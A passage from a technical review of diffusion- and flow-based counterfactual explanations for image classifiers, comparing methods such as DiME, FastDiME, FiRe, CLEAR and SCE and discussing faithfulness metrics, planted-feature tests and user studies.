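To get this clean image, DiME has the diffusion model fully denoise the current image at each step, without steering. The classifier's gradient on the result guides the next step. Starting from step 60, the full denoising takes up to 60 runs of the diffusion model, then 59, then 58, and so on, for a total of about 1,800 runs per explanation. Computing the exact gradient back through all these runs would take too much memory, so DiME approximates it with the gradient at the clean image, divided by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.

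Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, replaced the inner run with a one-step estimate. The diffusion model already predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current image, so one can solve the mixing formula for the clean image:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If the mouth could be open or closed, the estimate shows a blurred mixture of both, and the classifier's gradient may be less reliable there. The blur fades as the noise decreases.

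FastDiME took 46 minutes for 1,000 faces, while DiME took more than 12 hours on the same hardware. FastDiME's flip rate for smiling was slightly higher than DiME's, but its FID was worse, at 4.18 compared with 3.17. A variant with a second pass had an FID of 3.24 and took about an hour and a half.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) addressed a related weakness in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. Even on a clean image, an ordinary classifier's gradient can point towards the faint patterns of an adversarial example. Their method, DVCE, adds a second, robust classifier trained against such examples, whose gradients tend to correspond to visible features. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), DVCE projects the robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around the gradient of the classifier under study whenever the two disagree.

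If the cone allows an angle of 30 degrees and the gradients are 70 degrees apart, the projection moves the robust gradient to the edge of the cone, 30 degrees from the gradient of the classifier being explained. The result combines both gradients, so some of the visible change may come from features the helper responds to. A narrower cone keeps the explanation closer to the classifier being explained but makes the helper less effective at suppressing faint patterns.

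### Keeping the edit in one region

Steering an image to add a smile may also change the hair or background. FastDiME limits such changes with a mask. It compares its estimate of the clean image with the photograph, marks the places where they differ most and restores the photograph elsewhere. It starts using the mask halfway through the run, when the estimate is no longer very blurred. ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead restores the surroundings in an extra pass at the end. Weng and colleagues object that this pass runs without the classifier, so the predicted label could change back.

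Masks are well suited to small objects. Weng and colleagues used FastDiME to remove pacemakers from chest X-rays, then ran separate classifiers of enlarged hearts on the edited images. In the training data of these classifiers, 100%, 75% or 50% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart also showed a pacemaker. Removing the pacemaker lowered the average confidence that the heart was enlarged by 0.40 for the 100% classifier and by 0.14 for the 75% classifier, and barely changed it for the 50% classifier. This is good evidence that the test can measure how much a classifier depends on pacemakers, because the researchers set the degree of bias themselves. An edit might also alter the heart. To reduce this risk, they trained the classifier that steers the edit only on images with the disease.

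Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) introduced RCSB in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*. The method changes only a selected region of the image, so the explanation shows what would have to be different there if everything else stayed the same. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *FiRe* that a fixed region may no longer fit once the image has begun to change. *MaskDiME* (2026) addresses this by using the classifier's gradients to update the region during the run.

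Confining edits to a mask greatly improves the usual scores. When Zeng and colleagues built up FiRe step by step on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face images, the FID for smiling was 19.13 without a mask, 9.41 with a mask like MaskDiME's and 3.97 with their own. Part of this improvement is automatic, because every pixel outside the mask is copied from a real photograph. On sFID, a version of FID that reduces the influence of unchanged regions, their mask lowered the score only from 30.2 to 24.3. The two scores have different scales, but the contrast suggests that copying accounts for much of the gain.

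Explaining a classifier with a confined edit means assuming that the evidence lies in a limited region and that the program has found it. FiRe and CLEAR, a related method from 2026, both rank the pixels by their importance to the classifier, select a fixed percentage from the top of the ranking and keep only the largest connected patch. If a classifier relies on both eyes, the patch may contain only one of them. The researchers choose the percentage for each task, using 5% for smiling, 12% for age and 20% for a pacemaker. These choices are sensible, but they make the explanation depend on how widely the researchers expect the evidence to spread.

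Suppose a classifier uses both ears and lawns to recognise dogs, and the mask covers only the head of a cat on a sofa. Changing the ears may be enough to change the label, and the sofa will stay the same. This doesn't show that the background is irrelevant to the classifier, because the method never tried to change it. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *CLEAR* that leaving the pixels outside the mask untouched doesn't show that the mask covered the right region.

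Jeanneret and colleagues had already criticised rewarding explanations for changing few attributes. In CelebA, smiling correlates with several other labels, so a method that reveals such correlations in a classifier will change many attributes and score worse than one that edits only the mouth. They proposed comparing how attributes change together in the explanations with how they occur together in the data. On this measure DiME did slightly better than MaskDiME and FiRe, although for smiling it changed 3.72 attributes on average and FiRe only 1.71. But the data can contain correlations that the classifier ignores, so neither measure shows whether an explanation is right about the classifier.

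### Flow matching for counterfactual images

The most recent methods replace the diffusion model with flow matching, in which an image follows a learned velocity field $v_\theta$:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt} = v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

Here $c$ is any extra information that the network receives, such as a class. For points $x_t$ on the straight line from a starting point $x_0$ to an endpoint $x_1$, training minimises

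$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\rVert^2$$

Many such lines pass near any given point, and the network learns the average of their velocities, so the paths it generates can bend even though each training line is straight. The methods differ mainly in what they use as $x_0$, $x_1$ and $c$.

In *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), $x_0$ is random noise, $x_1$ is the latent vector of a real image and $c$ is the class that the classifier predicts for that image. To turn a 4 into a 9, the program runs the flow backwards with the label 4, which is meant to remove the class information and leave the handwriting style. It then runs the flow forwards with the label 9. Cao and colleagues call this a leap. They prefer many short leaps to one full leap because a full leap completely replaces the original class information, while short leaps blend the two classes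 gradually.

The leaps stop once the label changes, but an image just past the boundary of a poor classifier may not belong to the new class. Cao and colleagues therefore add optional leaps that strengthen the target class further. They compared the two kinds of image by adding them to the training data of a weak classifier of galaxy photographs. Adding as many images as possible from just past the boundary lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the strengthened images raised it to 82.4%. The strengthened images are evidently better examples of their class, but images near the boundary can be more informative for explaining the classifier because they show where it goes wrong.

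CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, trains a flow without noise, taking $x_0$ from real images of one class and $x_1$ from real images of another. The network receives both classes as $c$. Random pairs would make the flow hard to learn, so CounterFlow pairs each image with the most similar one in a batch from the other class, measured in an autoencoder's latent space. An additional loss trains the flow to pass through images that the classifier assigns to the target class. After training, one run of the flow can turn an image of a frog into one of a ship.

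FiRe and CLEAR instead steer each image with the classifier's gradients, as DiME does. FiRe adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and keeps the noise level constant. A flow model predicts a clean image in a single step, and the classifier's gradient then changes the noisy image. This cycle repeats up to 15 times, stopping once confidence in the target class reaches 0.85. The noise level has to suit the task. With half the usual noise, the flip rate for smiling on CelebA-HQ fell from 99.9% to 87.3%, and with twice the usual noise, the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6.

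CLEAR works on the latent vectors of an autoencoder and adds the classifier's push to the velocity of the flow. The two can point in opposite directions, because the flow moves towards a natural picture and the classifier's gradient towards the target class. Zeng and colleagues split the push into a part along the flow and a part at right angles to it. When the part along the flow opposes it, CLEAR removes the fraction

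$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right)$$

where $u$ is the push and $v$ the velocity. If the cosine of the angle between them is −0.1, the fraction is 0.2, so 80% of the opposing part remains. For smiling, removing the opposing part entirely lowered the flip rate from 99.6% to 95.6%, while keeping all of it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47.

| Method | The flow connects | Conditioned on | Works on | Information from the classifier |
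|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeapFactual | Noise and real images | Predicted class | Latent vectors | Labels |
| CounterFlow | Real images of two classes | Both classes | Pixels | Labels, and gradients during training |
| FiRe | Noise and real images | Nothing | Pixels | Gradients for each explanation |
| CLEAR | Noise and real images | Nothing | Latent vectors | Gradients for each explanation |

LeapFactual doesn't need gradients, so it can explain even a human annotator, but the labels it learns from carry little information about how a classifier reaches its answer. Suppose every cat in the training images has pointed ears and sits on a sofa, and every dog has floppy ears and stands on a lawn. The earlier classifier A, which uses only the ears, and classifier B, which uses only the background, would then agree on the label of every training image. LeapFactual would so learn the same flow for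 both, and any difference between the explanations would come from where the leaps stop.

CounterFlow can in principle distinguish the two classifiers because its additional loss uses their gradients. But much of what it shows probably comes from the classes themselves, since it still changed the label of 68.9% of CIFAR-10 images without that loss. Sevellec and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a less accurate version of the classifier (86.3%), and the flip rate stayed at 100%. They take this as a sign that the method works for different classifiers. Knowing whether the images for the two classifiers differed would be more informative.

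### Flip rates, realism and cost

FiRe, CLEAR and several diffusion methods have results for the same classifiers on CelebA-HQ:

| Method | Smiling: flip rate | Smiling: FID | Age: flip rate | Age: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 97.0% | 18.7 |
| RCSB | 98.9% | 3.04 | 99.4% | 4.92 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.51 | 99.6% | 4.43 |
| CLEAR | 99.6% | 2.18 | 100.0% | 4.11 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 1.98 | 99.9% | 3.02 |

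Flip rates on faces are now so close to 100% that they hardly separate the methods, but ImageNet is harder. Zeng and colleagues tested CLEAR on three pairs of ImageNet classes, one of sorrel horses and zebras and two of cats. DiME never changed the label, and FastDiME changed it in 14% to 20% of cases. DVCE succeeded in 57.8% of cases for horses and zebras and in almost all cases for the cats. CLEAR changed nearly every label, but RCSB made more realistic images for all three pairs. For horses and zebras, RCSB had an FID of 8.0 and a flip rate of 94.7%, compared with 24.3 and 99.9% for CLEAR.

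FiRe took 6.4 minutes for 1,000 CelebA faces, about a third of MaskDiME's time. CLEAR was 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME on the larger CelebA-HQ images. These ratios come from different image sizes and batch sizes, so they don't show whether FiRe or CLEAR is faster. They also exclude training time. FiRe needs one new flow model for each collection of images, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four processors, while CLEAR uses existing models.

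LeapFactual and CounterFlow have no results on these faces. Sevellec and colleagues compared the two on MNIST digits with the same classifier. CounterFlow changed the label in 99.6% of cases and made more realistic digits of the target class, while LeapFactual stayed closer to the original digit. LeapFactual needed about 0.9 million arithmetic operations per explanation, against 175 million for CounterFlow, because it works on short latent vectors. Sevellec and colleagues considered LeapFactual's autoencoder too lossy to use on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, CounterFlow changed the label in 100% of cases, while FastDiME did so in only 16% and needed about 900 times as much computation. FastDiME used an existing diffusion model for natural images, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do with a model trained on CIFAR-10.

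### What became of the gradual path

Most of these methods produce one finished image and record whether its label changed. A flip rate of 100% can occur whether the classifier switches abruptly or responds steadily. The confidence of the finished image also depends on the stopping rule. When Jeanneret and colleagues stopped DiME's steering as soon as the label changed, the average confidence in the target class was 0.65 among the successful images, compared with 0.92 when they steered to the end.

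The images inside a diffusion run go from noisy to clean, and both classes may be mixed in at any point, so the series does not serve as an interpolation path between the classes. The image halfway through a run is a partly steered picture under noise, not a picture halfway between a cat and a dog. A classifier's confidence on it mostly reflects how that classifier reacts to noise.

The clean estimates suit the classifier better but still don't form a proper path. In FastDiME they become sharper as the run continues, so a rise in confidence may come from a clearer picture rather than a stronger smile. In DiME each estimate comes from a separate random run and can differ from its neighbour in details unrelated to the target class. The first estimate in the series is also made from the noisy image and may already differ from the photograph.

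LeapFactual comes closer to a gradual path, because it moves in short leaps and can decode an image and record the classifier's label after each one. Cao and colleagues show in a simplified two-dimensional example that such a path can cross a third class, as a path from cat to dog might cross fox. They also varied the number of leaps on generated faces, using an existing image-and-text model in place of a human judge. The share of faces with the requested label was 70.6% after 5 leaps, 95.7% after 10 and 99.3% after 20, while the faces became steadily less like the originals. These percentages describe many faces together, so they don't show how the confidence changed for any one face.

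Sevellec and colleagues print series of images along CounterFlow's path, with a coloured border for the predicted class. In most series the label changes early, and the rest of the path makes the new object more convincing. They conclude that most of the path makes the image more realistic rather than changing the classifier's decision. However, the additional loss rewards the target class at every point of the path except the start, so training encourages an early change. The border shows only the class with the highest confidence, so readers can't see how steeply the confidence changes.

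Another reason for caution about the middle of this path is that halfway images should tend to resemble double exposures, apart from the influence of the additional loss. A flow that learns its objective perfectly produces images at time $t$ with the same distribution as the training points $x_t$, which for CounterFlow are pixel-by-pixel mixtures of two photographs. Sevellec and colleagues found no visible degradation in the middle, but their images were at most 32 pixels wide, and the problem may be easier to see in larger ones.

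FiRe could provide a confidence curve with almost no extra computation, since the classifier already processes a clean image after every update. Stopping at confidences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 as well as 0.85 would give a series of images of one face at increasing confidence. The number of updates would be a poor horizontal axis, though, because FiRe weakens its updates as the confidence approaches the threshold, and part of the curve's shape would come from that rule.

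Varying the strength of the steering restores the path more directly. Starting from the same noise each time, one generates a finished image with no steering, then more images with gradually stronger steering. Every image is clean, and the differences between neighbouring images come from the steering. This is easiest with a flow model such as CLEAR's, which adds no random noise after the start. DiME does add noise, so it would have to reuse the same random draws at every step for each image.

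Zeng and colleagues varied CLEAR's maximum strength for smiling, but they report averages over many faces:

| Maximum strength | Flip rate | FID | Other attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.5% | 2.21 | 1.30 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 2.18 | 1.30 |
| 12 | 99.7% | 5.82 | 3.40 |

Between 8 and 12, the flip rate hardly changes, but more than twice as many other attributes change. A flat stretch of the confidence curve could therefore coincide with considerable changes to the hair and background. Keeping the mask fixed helps when making such a series, because CLEAR otherwise selects a new region in each run and the edit may fall in different places in neighbouring images.

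## Tests of faithfulness and of use to people

The best diffusion and flow methods change the classifier's label for nearly every face and keep the face realistic. An explanation can score well on both and still mislead, because neither score measures whether the visible change is what the classifier responded to. Testing that is harder, and researchers don't agree on what makes an explanation faithful.

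### The dispute over realism

The argument for staying on the data manifold is that a generator excludes most adversarial patterns from the search. These patterns are a poor guide to how the classifier will treat ordinary photographs, which rarely contain them.

The argument against realism is that a strong generator can hide unnatural features that the classifier responds to. The generator may repair such a feature or fail to draw it, and the explanation will show a natural feature instead. Chai and colleagues' reconstructions removed adversarial patterns from faces, and the retina generator trained without the classifier could draw only healthy eyes.

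Suppose most of the dog pictures in a training set came from one website, which left a faint grid of compression marks on them. The classifier's logit for "dog" is $6g + 2a - 1$, where $g$ is 1 if the grid is present and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the floppiness of the ears, from 0 to 1. For a cat with upright ears and no grid, adding the grid would raise the confidence in "dog" from 0.27 to 0.99. A generator trained on clean photographs can't draw the grid, so the search makes the ears floppy instead, which raises the confidence to 0.73. The label changes and the picture looks realistic, but it shows the viewer only the weaker of the two features.

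Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) turn this objection into two definitions in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. A counterfactual for the target class $y^+$ is plausible if it could be a draw from $p(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution of real images in that class. It is faithful if it could be a draw from $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, has learned. A separate generator models the real images, so it helps make counterfactuals plausible but may not make them more faithful.

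One example turns a handwritten 9 into a 7 by three methods. Wachter's search over pixels returns an image that is almost indistinguishable from the 9. A method that looks for confident predictions returns something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder as xGEM does, returns a convincing 7, though its shape may come from the autoencoder. The classifier gives all three images a high probability of being a 7, so we can't tell from the label which one best describes the classifier.

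Part of the disagreement is about what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a classifier will treat next month's X-rays can reasonably ignore patterns that no scanner produces. But scanners leave marks on images, and a generator may remove a rare mark as noise. The argument for realistic explanations is therefore strongest when the generator has learned the flaws of real images as well as their content.

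### Measuring what the classifier has learned

An ordinary classifier doesn't come with a distribution over images, so Altmeyer and colleagues derive one from its logits. They treat an image as more probable under class $y$ the higher its logit $f_y(x)$, with $p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}$. To sample from this distribution, they start from a random image and repeat the step

$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla f_y(x_j) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

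The gradient raises the logit, and the random noise $r_j$ keeps the samples varied. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from these samples, and its implausibility is its average distance from real training images of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, uses no generator. It looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$L_{class}(x') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') - \lambda_2\, f_{y^+}(x') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

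where $L_{class}$ is the error relative to the target class, $d$ is the distance from the original and $\Omega$ grows with the number of classes that the classifier can't rule out. The counterfactual should look realistic only if the classifier has learned what realistic members of the class look like. An odd result is then information about the classifier.

On handwritten digits, ECCCo's images were at most slightly more faithful than REVISE's, and they were clearly less plausible. For a simple network, unfaithfulness was 0.243 for ECCCo and 0.248 for REVISE, while implausibility was 0.420 for ECCCo and 0.301 for REVISE. For a convolutional network, both methods had an unfaithfulness of 0.248, and REVISE's images were again more plausible.

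Tabular data support the idea better. On housing data, with an ensemble of ordinary networks, ECCCo had an unfaithfulness of 3.69 and REVISE 3.96. With networks also trained to model the data, ECCCo had 1.40 and REVISE 1.39. These results fit the claim by Altmeyer and colleagues that faithfulness and plausibility coincide when the classifier has learned a realistic picture of its classes.

The problem with the definition is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding an arbitrary function $h(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it multiplies $p_\theta(x \mid y)$ by a factor proportional to $e^{h(x)}$. Two classifiers that assign the same class probabilities to every possible image can thus have different learned distributions, and the same counterfactual can be faithful to one and unfaithful to the other. Ordinary training does not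 determine $h$. The distinction between plausible and faithful still holds, but the measure makes most sense for models also trained to generate data.

### Realistic edits that exploit a quirk

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) keep the generator but argue that it is not enough. A classifier's logit has small local rises and dips, even between realistic images, so a search for the smallest realistic change that flips the label can end on one of them.

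Suppose the logit for "smiling" is

$$f = 4s - 2 + 0.5\sin(50b)$$

where $s$ is the width of the smile, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is a change in the brightness of the skin. A face with $s = 0.4$ and $b = 0$ has a logit of −0.4. Widening the smile by a little more than 0.1 changes the label. So does raising the brightness by 0.02, which brings the logit to 0.02. Both faces are realistic, and the brighter one is closer to the original. Yet brightness has no lasting effect: at 0.06, the logit is back to −0.33 and the label has reverted.

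Averaging the classifier's gradient over nearby images fixes this. The effect of brightness averages to zero over a full wave of the ripple, leaving only the effect of the smile. Averaging directly would take too much computation, so Bender and colleagues train a copy of the classifier to reproduce the original's outputs on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two pictures. The copy also has smoother internal functions. Their method, SCE, follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model and stops only when the original classifier changes its label.

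SCE also restores most of the photograph at every step, which concentrates the edit in a few places. When it makes another explanation for the same picture, it blocks its earlier changes. For example, if removing a hat has already changed the label, the next explanation has to change something else, such as the background.

Smoothing carries a risk like that of a strong generator. If the classifier reacts sharply to a small mark, the smoothed copy may lose that reaction, and the search will then miss it. Whether to report such a reaction as a flaw or ignore it as a quirk depends on whether it would recur in other images, which smoothing alone can't show.

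### Planted features

The most direct way to know what an explanation ought to show is to build it into the classifier. Singla and colleagues did this with gender in a smile classifier. Bender and colleagues used three further cases:

- **Copyright tag.** They added a small tag to the corner of CelebA faces so that it went along with smiling.
- **Square.** Each synthetic picture shows a square on a plain background. The task concerns the brightness of the square, but the brightness of the background goes along with it and covers more pixels, so the classifier learned to use the background.
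- **Camelyon17.** All the malignant tissue samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

They compared SCE with three earlier diffusion methods on several scores. The non-adversarial rate is the share of label-changing images that also change the label given by a copy of the classifier, trained to imitate it from a different random start. The dominant rate is how often the edits change the feature that the classifier mainly uses, divided by how often that feature prevails over its competitor, so it can exceed 100%.

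The gain measures how much the explanations help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the right answers inspects the counterfactual images. When an edit has changed only the planted feature, the edited image goes into the training set with the original image's label, and the classifier trains further. The gain is the share of the classifier's errors that this further training removes, measured on test images without the planted correlation. For example, raising the accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the errors, so the gain is 50%.

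| Test | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Square | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
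| | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon17 | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

DiME's results show that a high flip rate can mean little. On the faces with the tag, DiME changed the label 88.5% of the time, but only about one in eight of these changes carried over to the copy. On the tissue samples, it flipped 93% of the labels, but almost never by changing the dominant feature. Training on its images made the classifier slightly worse.

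SCE's lead on the non-adversarial rate is weaker evidence in its favor than its gain. SCE searches with one copy of the classifier and is scored by another, so an edit that works on one will tend to work on the other. The gain is based on accuracy on real labels. It was lower in harder settings, falling from 69.6% to 30.9% when a vision transformer replaced the original network in the test with the tag.

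The same experiments are relevant to the dispute over realism. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE on Square, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4% and the gain from 93.4% to 32.8%. When they kept the diffusion model but removed the smoothing, the search changed the label in only 2% of cases. On this dataset, realism prevented many misleading edits but wasn't enough to find good ones. Square is very simple, so the results may well differ on photographs.

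### Carrying a change over to another model

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, the 2026 paper that introduced DiDAE, spells out what these scores are supposed to approximate. According to Bender and colleagues, a faithful counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ of an image $x$ meets three conditions:

1. It is a realistic image.
2. Realistic images very close to it also receive the new class.
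3. The change from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ points in the direction to which the classifier responds most strongly near $x$.

In the ripple example, the brighter face meets the realism condition but fails the other two, because nearby images soon return to the old label and the larger trend follows changes in the smile.

Nobody can check these conditions exactly for real images, because the data manifold is unknown. The benchmark therefore uses the non-adversarial rate again, along with a score for cases with two known features, such as hair colour and apparent gender. Let $\nu$ be how often the classifier follows its dominant feature when the two features conflict, and let $q$ be how often the edits change that feature at least as much as the other. The score is

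$$e^{-|\ln r|}, \qquad r = \frac{q}{\nu}$$

If the classifier follows gender in 80% of conflicts and 60% of the edits mainly change gender, $r$ and the score are both 0.75. If all the edits mainly change gender, $r$ is 1.25 and the score is 0.8. Unlike the older dominant rate, the score therefore penalises an explainer for showing the dominant feature too often as well as too rarely.

This can give a correct explanation a low score. A classifier might give gender slightly more weight than hair in every image, yet follow gender in only 55% of the cases where the two conflict, because other features often decide the outcome. An explainer that meets the condition on direction perfectly will always change gender slightly more than hair, so it will score 0.55.

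The non-adversarial rate also has a weakness, which the paper admits. Some adversarial patterns fool almost any classifier trained on the same data, so an edit with such a pattern carries over to the copy and passes the test. This seems to have raised SCE's score in the new benchmark. On a classifier of blond hair, 96.5% of its label changes carried over, compared with 82.7% for DiDAE, but in a random sample of its images, many faces had masks and strange textures painted on them.

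The non-adversarial rate can also make the opposite error. Suppose a hospital's classifier reacts to a faint texture because of an accident in its training, and the copy doesn't. An edit that adds the texture is a true explanation of the hospital's classifier, and it will matter if the hospital's images contain the texture, but the rate would count it as adversarial.

How serious this is depends on how the copy was trained. A copy trained on the original's outputs inherits the original's biases to the extent that they affect its outputs on the training images, so planted features usually carry over. A classifier trained on the labels alone might miss some of them. In both cases, transfer tests whether a feature is likely to matter to similar classifiers, so an explanation can be right about one classifier and still fail the test.

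Tests on the original classifier are closer to the aim. One test makes many small, realistic changes to the counterfactual image and counts how often the new label remains, which approximates the condition on neighbours. Another continues the edit past the point where the label changes and plots the classifier's confidence, which keeps rising for the smile but soon starts to fall for the ripple. Making the same edit to other images would show whether the response is general. These tests don't need a second classifier, but they do need a generator that can continue an edit smoothly.

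Bender and colleagues rank the gain above all their other scores because it depends on accuracy on real images, and because an edit without visible meaning should teach the classifier nothing useful. On blond hair, DiDAE's gain was 35.5%, averaged over four runs, compared with 23.4% for a single run of SCE. On Square, SCE's gain was 90.6% and DiDAE's was 77.0%.

However, the gain depends heavily on how one runs the repair. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 paper and 69.1% in the 2026 paper, which used a somewhat different set-up and averaged four runs. In the later experiments, DiME produced a label change that carried over for only 8% of the pictures. Bender and colleagues suspect, as the results suggest, that a few good examples were enough to repair the classifier on such a simple dataset. A high gain therefore shows that some of the images were useful, but a typical explanation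 may still be wrong.

### When the generator also does the scoring

*GRAIL*, by Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), explains classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms. To measure how much a stretch of the signal matters, it removes the stretch and fills the gap with a plausible alternative from a generator, as the inpainting methods do for pictures. An explanation counts as faithful if the stretches it ranks as important are the ones whose removal changes the classifier's output most. The score is a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

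The scores depend on what replaces a removed stretch of signal. Menadjiev and colleagues scored every method twice, once with realistic filling and once with a cruder replacement. On synthetic signals, their method scored 0.872 with realistic filling and −0.184 with the cruder replacement. Integrated gradients, the older method that Dravid and colleagues adapted to latent paths, scored −0.288 and 0.568, respectively. Each method did well when the scoring removed evidence in a similar way to the method itself, and the ranking reversed completely.

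On real electrocardiograms, the conflict was milder. GRAIL scored 0.828 with realistic filling, well ahead of every other method, but 0.374 with crude replacement, behind the best competitor's 0.517. Reporting both scores at least shows readers how much of a lead comes from the choice of removal method.

Menadjiev and colleagues found that a better generator can make the measure harder to interpret. GRAIL usually uses a fairly simple statistical model as its generator, but it can use a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model instead. The more expressive the generator, the more its fillings resembled those of the crude replacement. Measured faithfulness could then rise while the contrast between realistic and unrealistic removal, which gives the score its meaning, weakened.

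They also tested the generator directly. If its predictions are right, real values should fall in the lowest tenth of its predicted range a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other share. The largest gap between observed and expected shares was 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is ideal. The fit was poor on the same kinds of signal where the explanations scored as most faithful, so a high faithfulness score is weak evidence that the generator models the data well.

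These results come from signals, so it is still unclear whether the same blurring occurs with images. The scoring problem does occur with images. Chang and colleagues tested FIDO's maps with the same inpainter that had produced them, and SCE did best on a score that resembles its own search. It is safer to score explanations with a generator, or a way of removing evidence, that was not used to make them.

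### Whether people can predict the classifier

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still teach people nothing. In the StylEx study, people reliably recognised the attributes. In another study, trainee pathologists made better diagnoses after an hour with synthetic tumours. Neither study tested whether people could predict a classifier's outputs.

Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran such a test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, using a text classifier that predicted whether film reviews were positive and a tabular data classifier that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One of the five kinds of explanation was a path across the decision boundary. To make it, a program sampled variants of the input, picked one from the other class with as few edits as possible, and applied the edits one by one, starting with the one that changed the scores least. Users saw up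 to four steps, with the classifier's scores at each.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. In one type of test, they studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other type, they predicted how an edit to a given input would affect the classifier's output, once without and once with an explanation of the original prediction.

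The explained examples in the test on new inputs differed from the test items, so people couldn't copy the answer from an explanation. Right and wrong predictions by the classifier were equally common, so knowing the true label didn't help. The round without explanations shows how much people learn from the examples alone.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after users saw the boundary paths.

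| Test | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text | −1.9 | −15.2 to 11.3 |
| Tabular data | 5.3 | −4.8 to 15.4 |
| New inputs | −0.9 | −12.8 to 11.0 |
| Edited inputs | 2.5 | −9.1 to 14.1 |

The rows for text and tabular data contain the same answers as the rows for new and edited inputs, grouped differently. The intervals are wide enough to include both a useful improvement and a clear loss, so the study doesn't show whether the paths help.

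Only two of the 20 comparisons in the study were significant at the 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.3 points (interval 2.4 to 20.1), and explanations that compared an input with a similar known example raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points (interval 1.0 to 18.1). Even these results deserve some caution, because chance would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons.

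One of the failures suggests why a path may not help. The classifier judged a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and users had to predict its answer after several words had changed. The boundary path ended at a negative review that began with "a sappy film", but it was hard to tell whether this resembled the new sentence in ways that affected the classifier's answer. Altogether, only 7 of 13 answers on this item were right after users had seen their explanations. A path shows one way across the boundary, so users have to guess which parts of it apply to a different change. The same difficulty should arise with images, especially when ears, fur and background change together.

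Users also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not reliably indicate whether the explanation helped, so asking people whether they like an explanation or find it clear is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points for text and between −2.6 and 5.3 points for tabular data.

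The largest test with images, reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), made a similar comparison with 240 participants. The researchers built a generator of synthetic pictures that let them bias single attributes and measure how much each one mattered to the classifier. Participants had to identify the relevant attributes. Some saw counterfactual images from an invertible neural network, which can turn a picture into a latent vector and back without loss. Others saw concept-based explanations, or only a collection of pictures with the classifier's predictions.

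The plain collection of pictures, sorted by the classifier's output, beat the concept-based explanations. The counterfactual images did about as well as the collection, though they let participants identify some attributes more accurately. This is discouraging for generated explanations, because anyone can sort ordinary pictures this way with almost no effort. The test was fair, since the researchers knew which attributes were relevant. However, synthetic pictures have few attributes, and a collection of real photographs may be much harder to learn from.

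Bender and colleagues cite user studies in which heatmaps helped people judge a model's decisions no more than the most similar training images did. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank heatmaps barely predicted whether the heatmaps helped people.

A fair test of interpolation would follow the same pattern. One group would see series of generated images with the classifier's confidence curves, and another would see the same number of real photographs with its confidence for each. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers on new photographs, including some where features that usually occur together appear separately.

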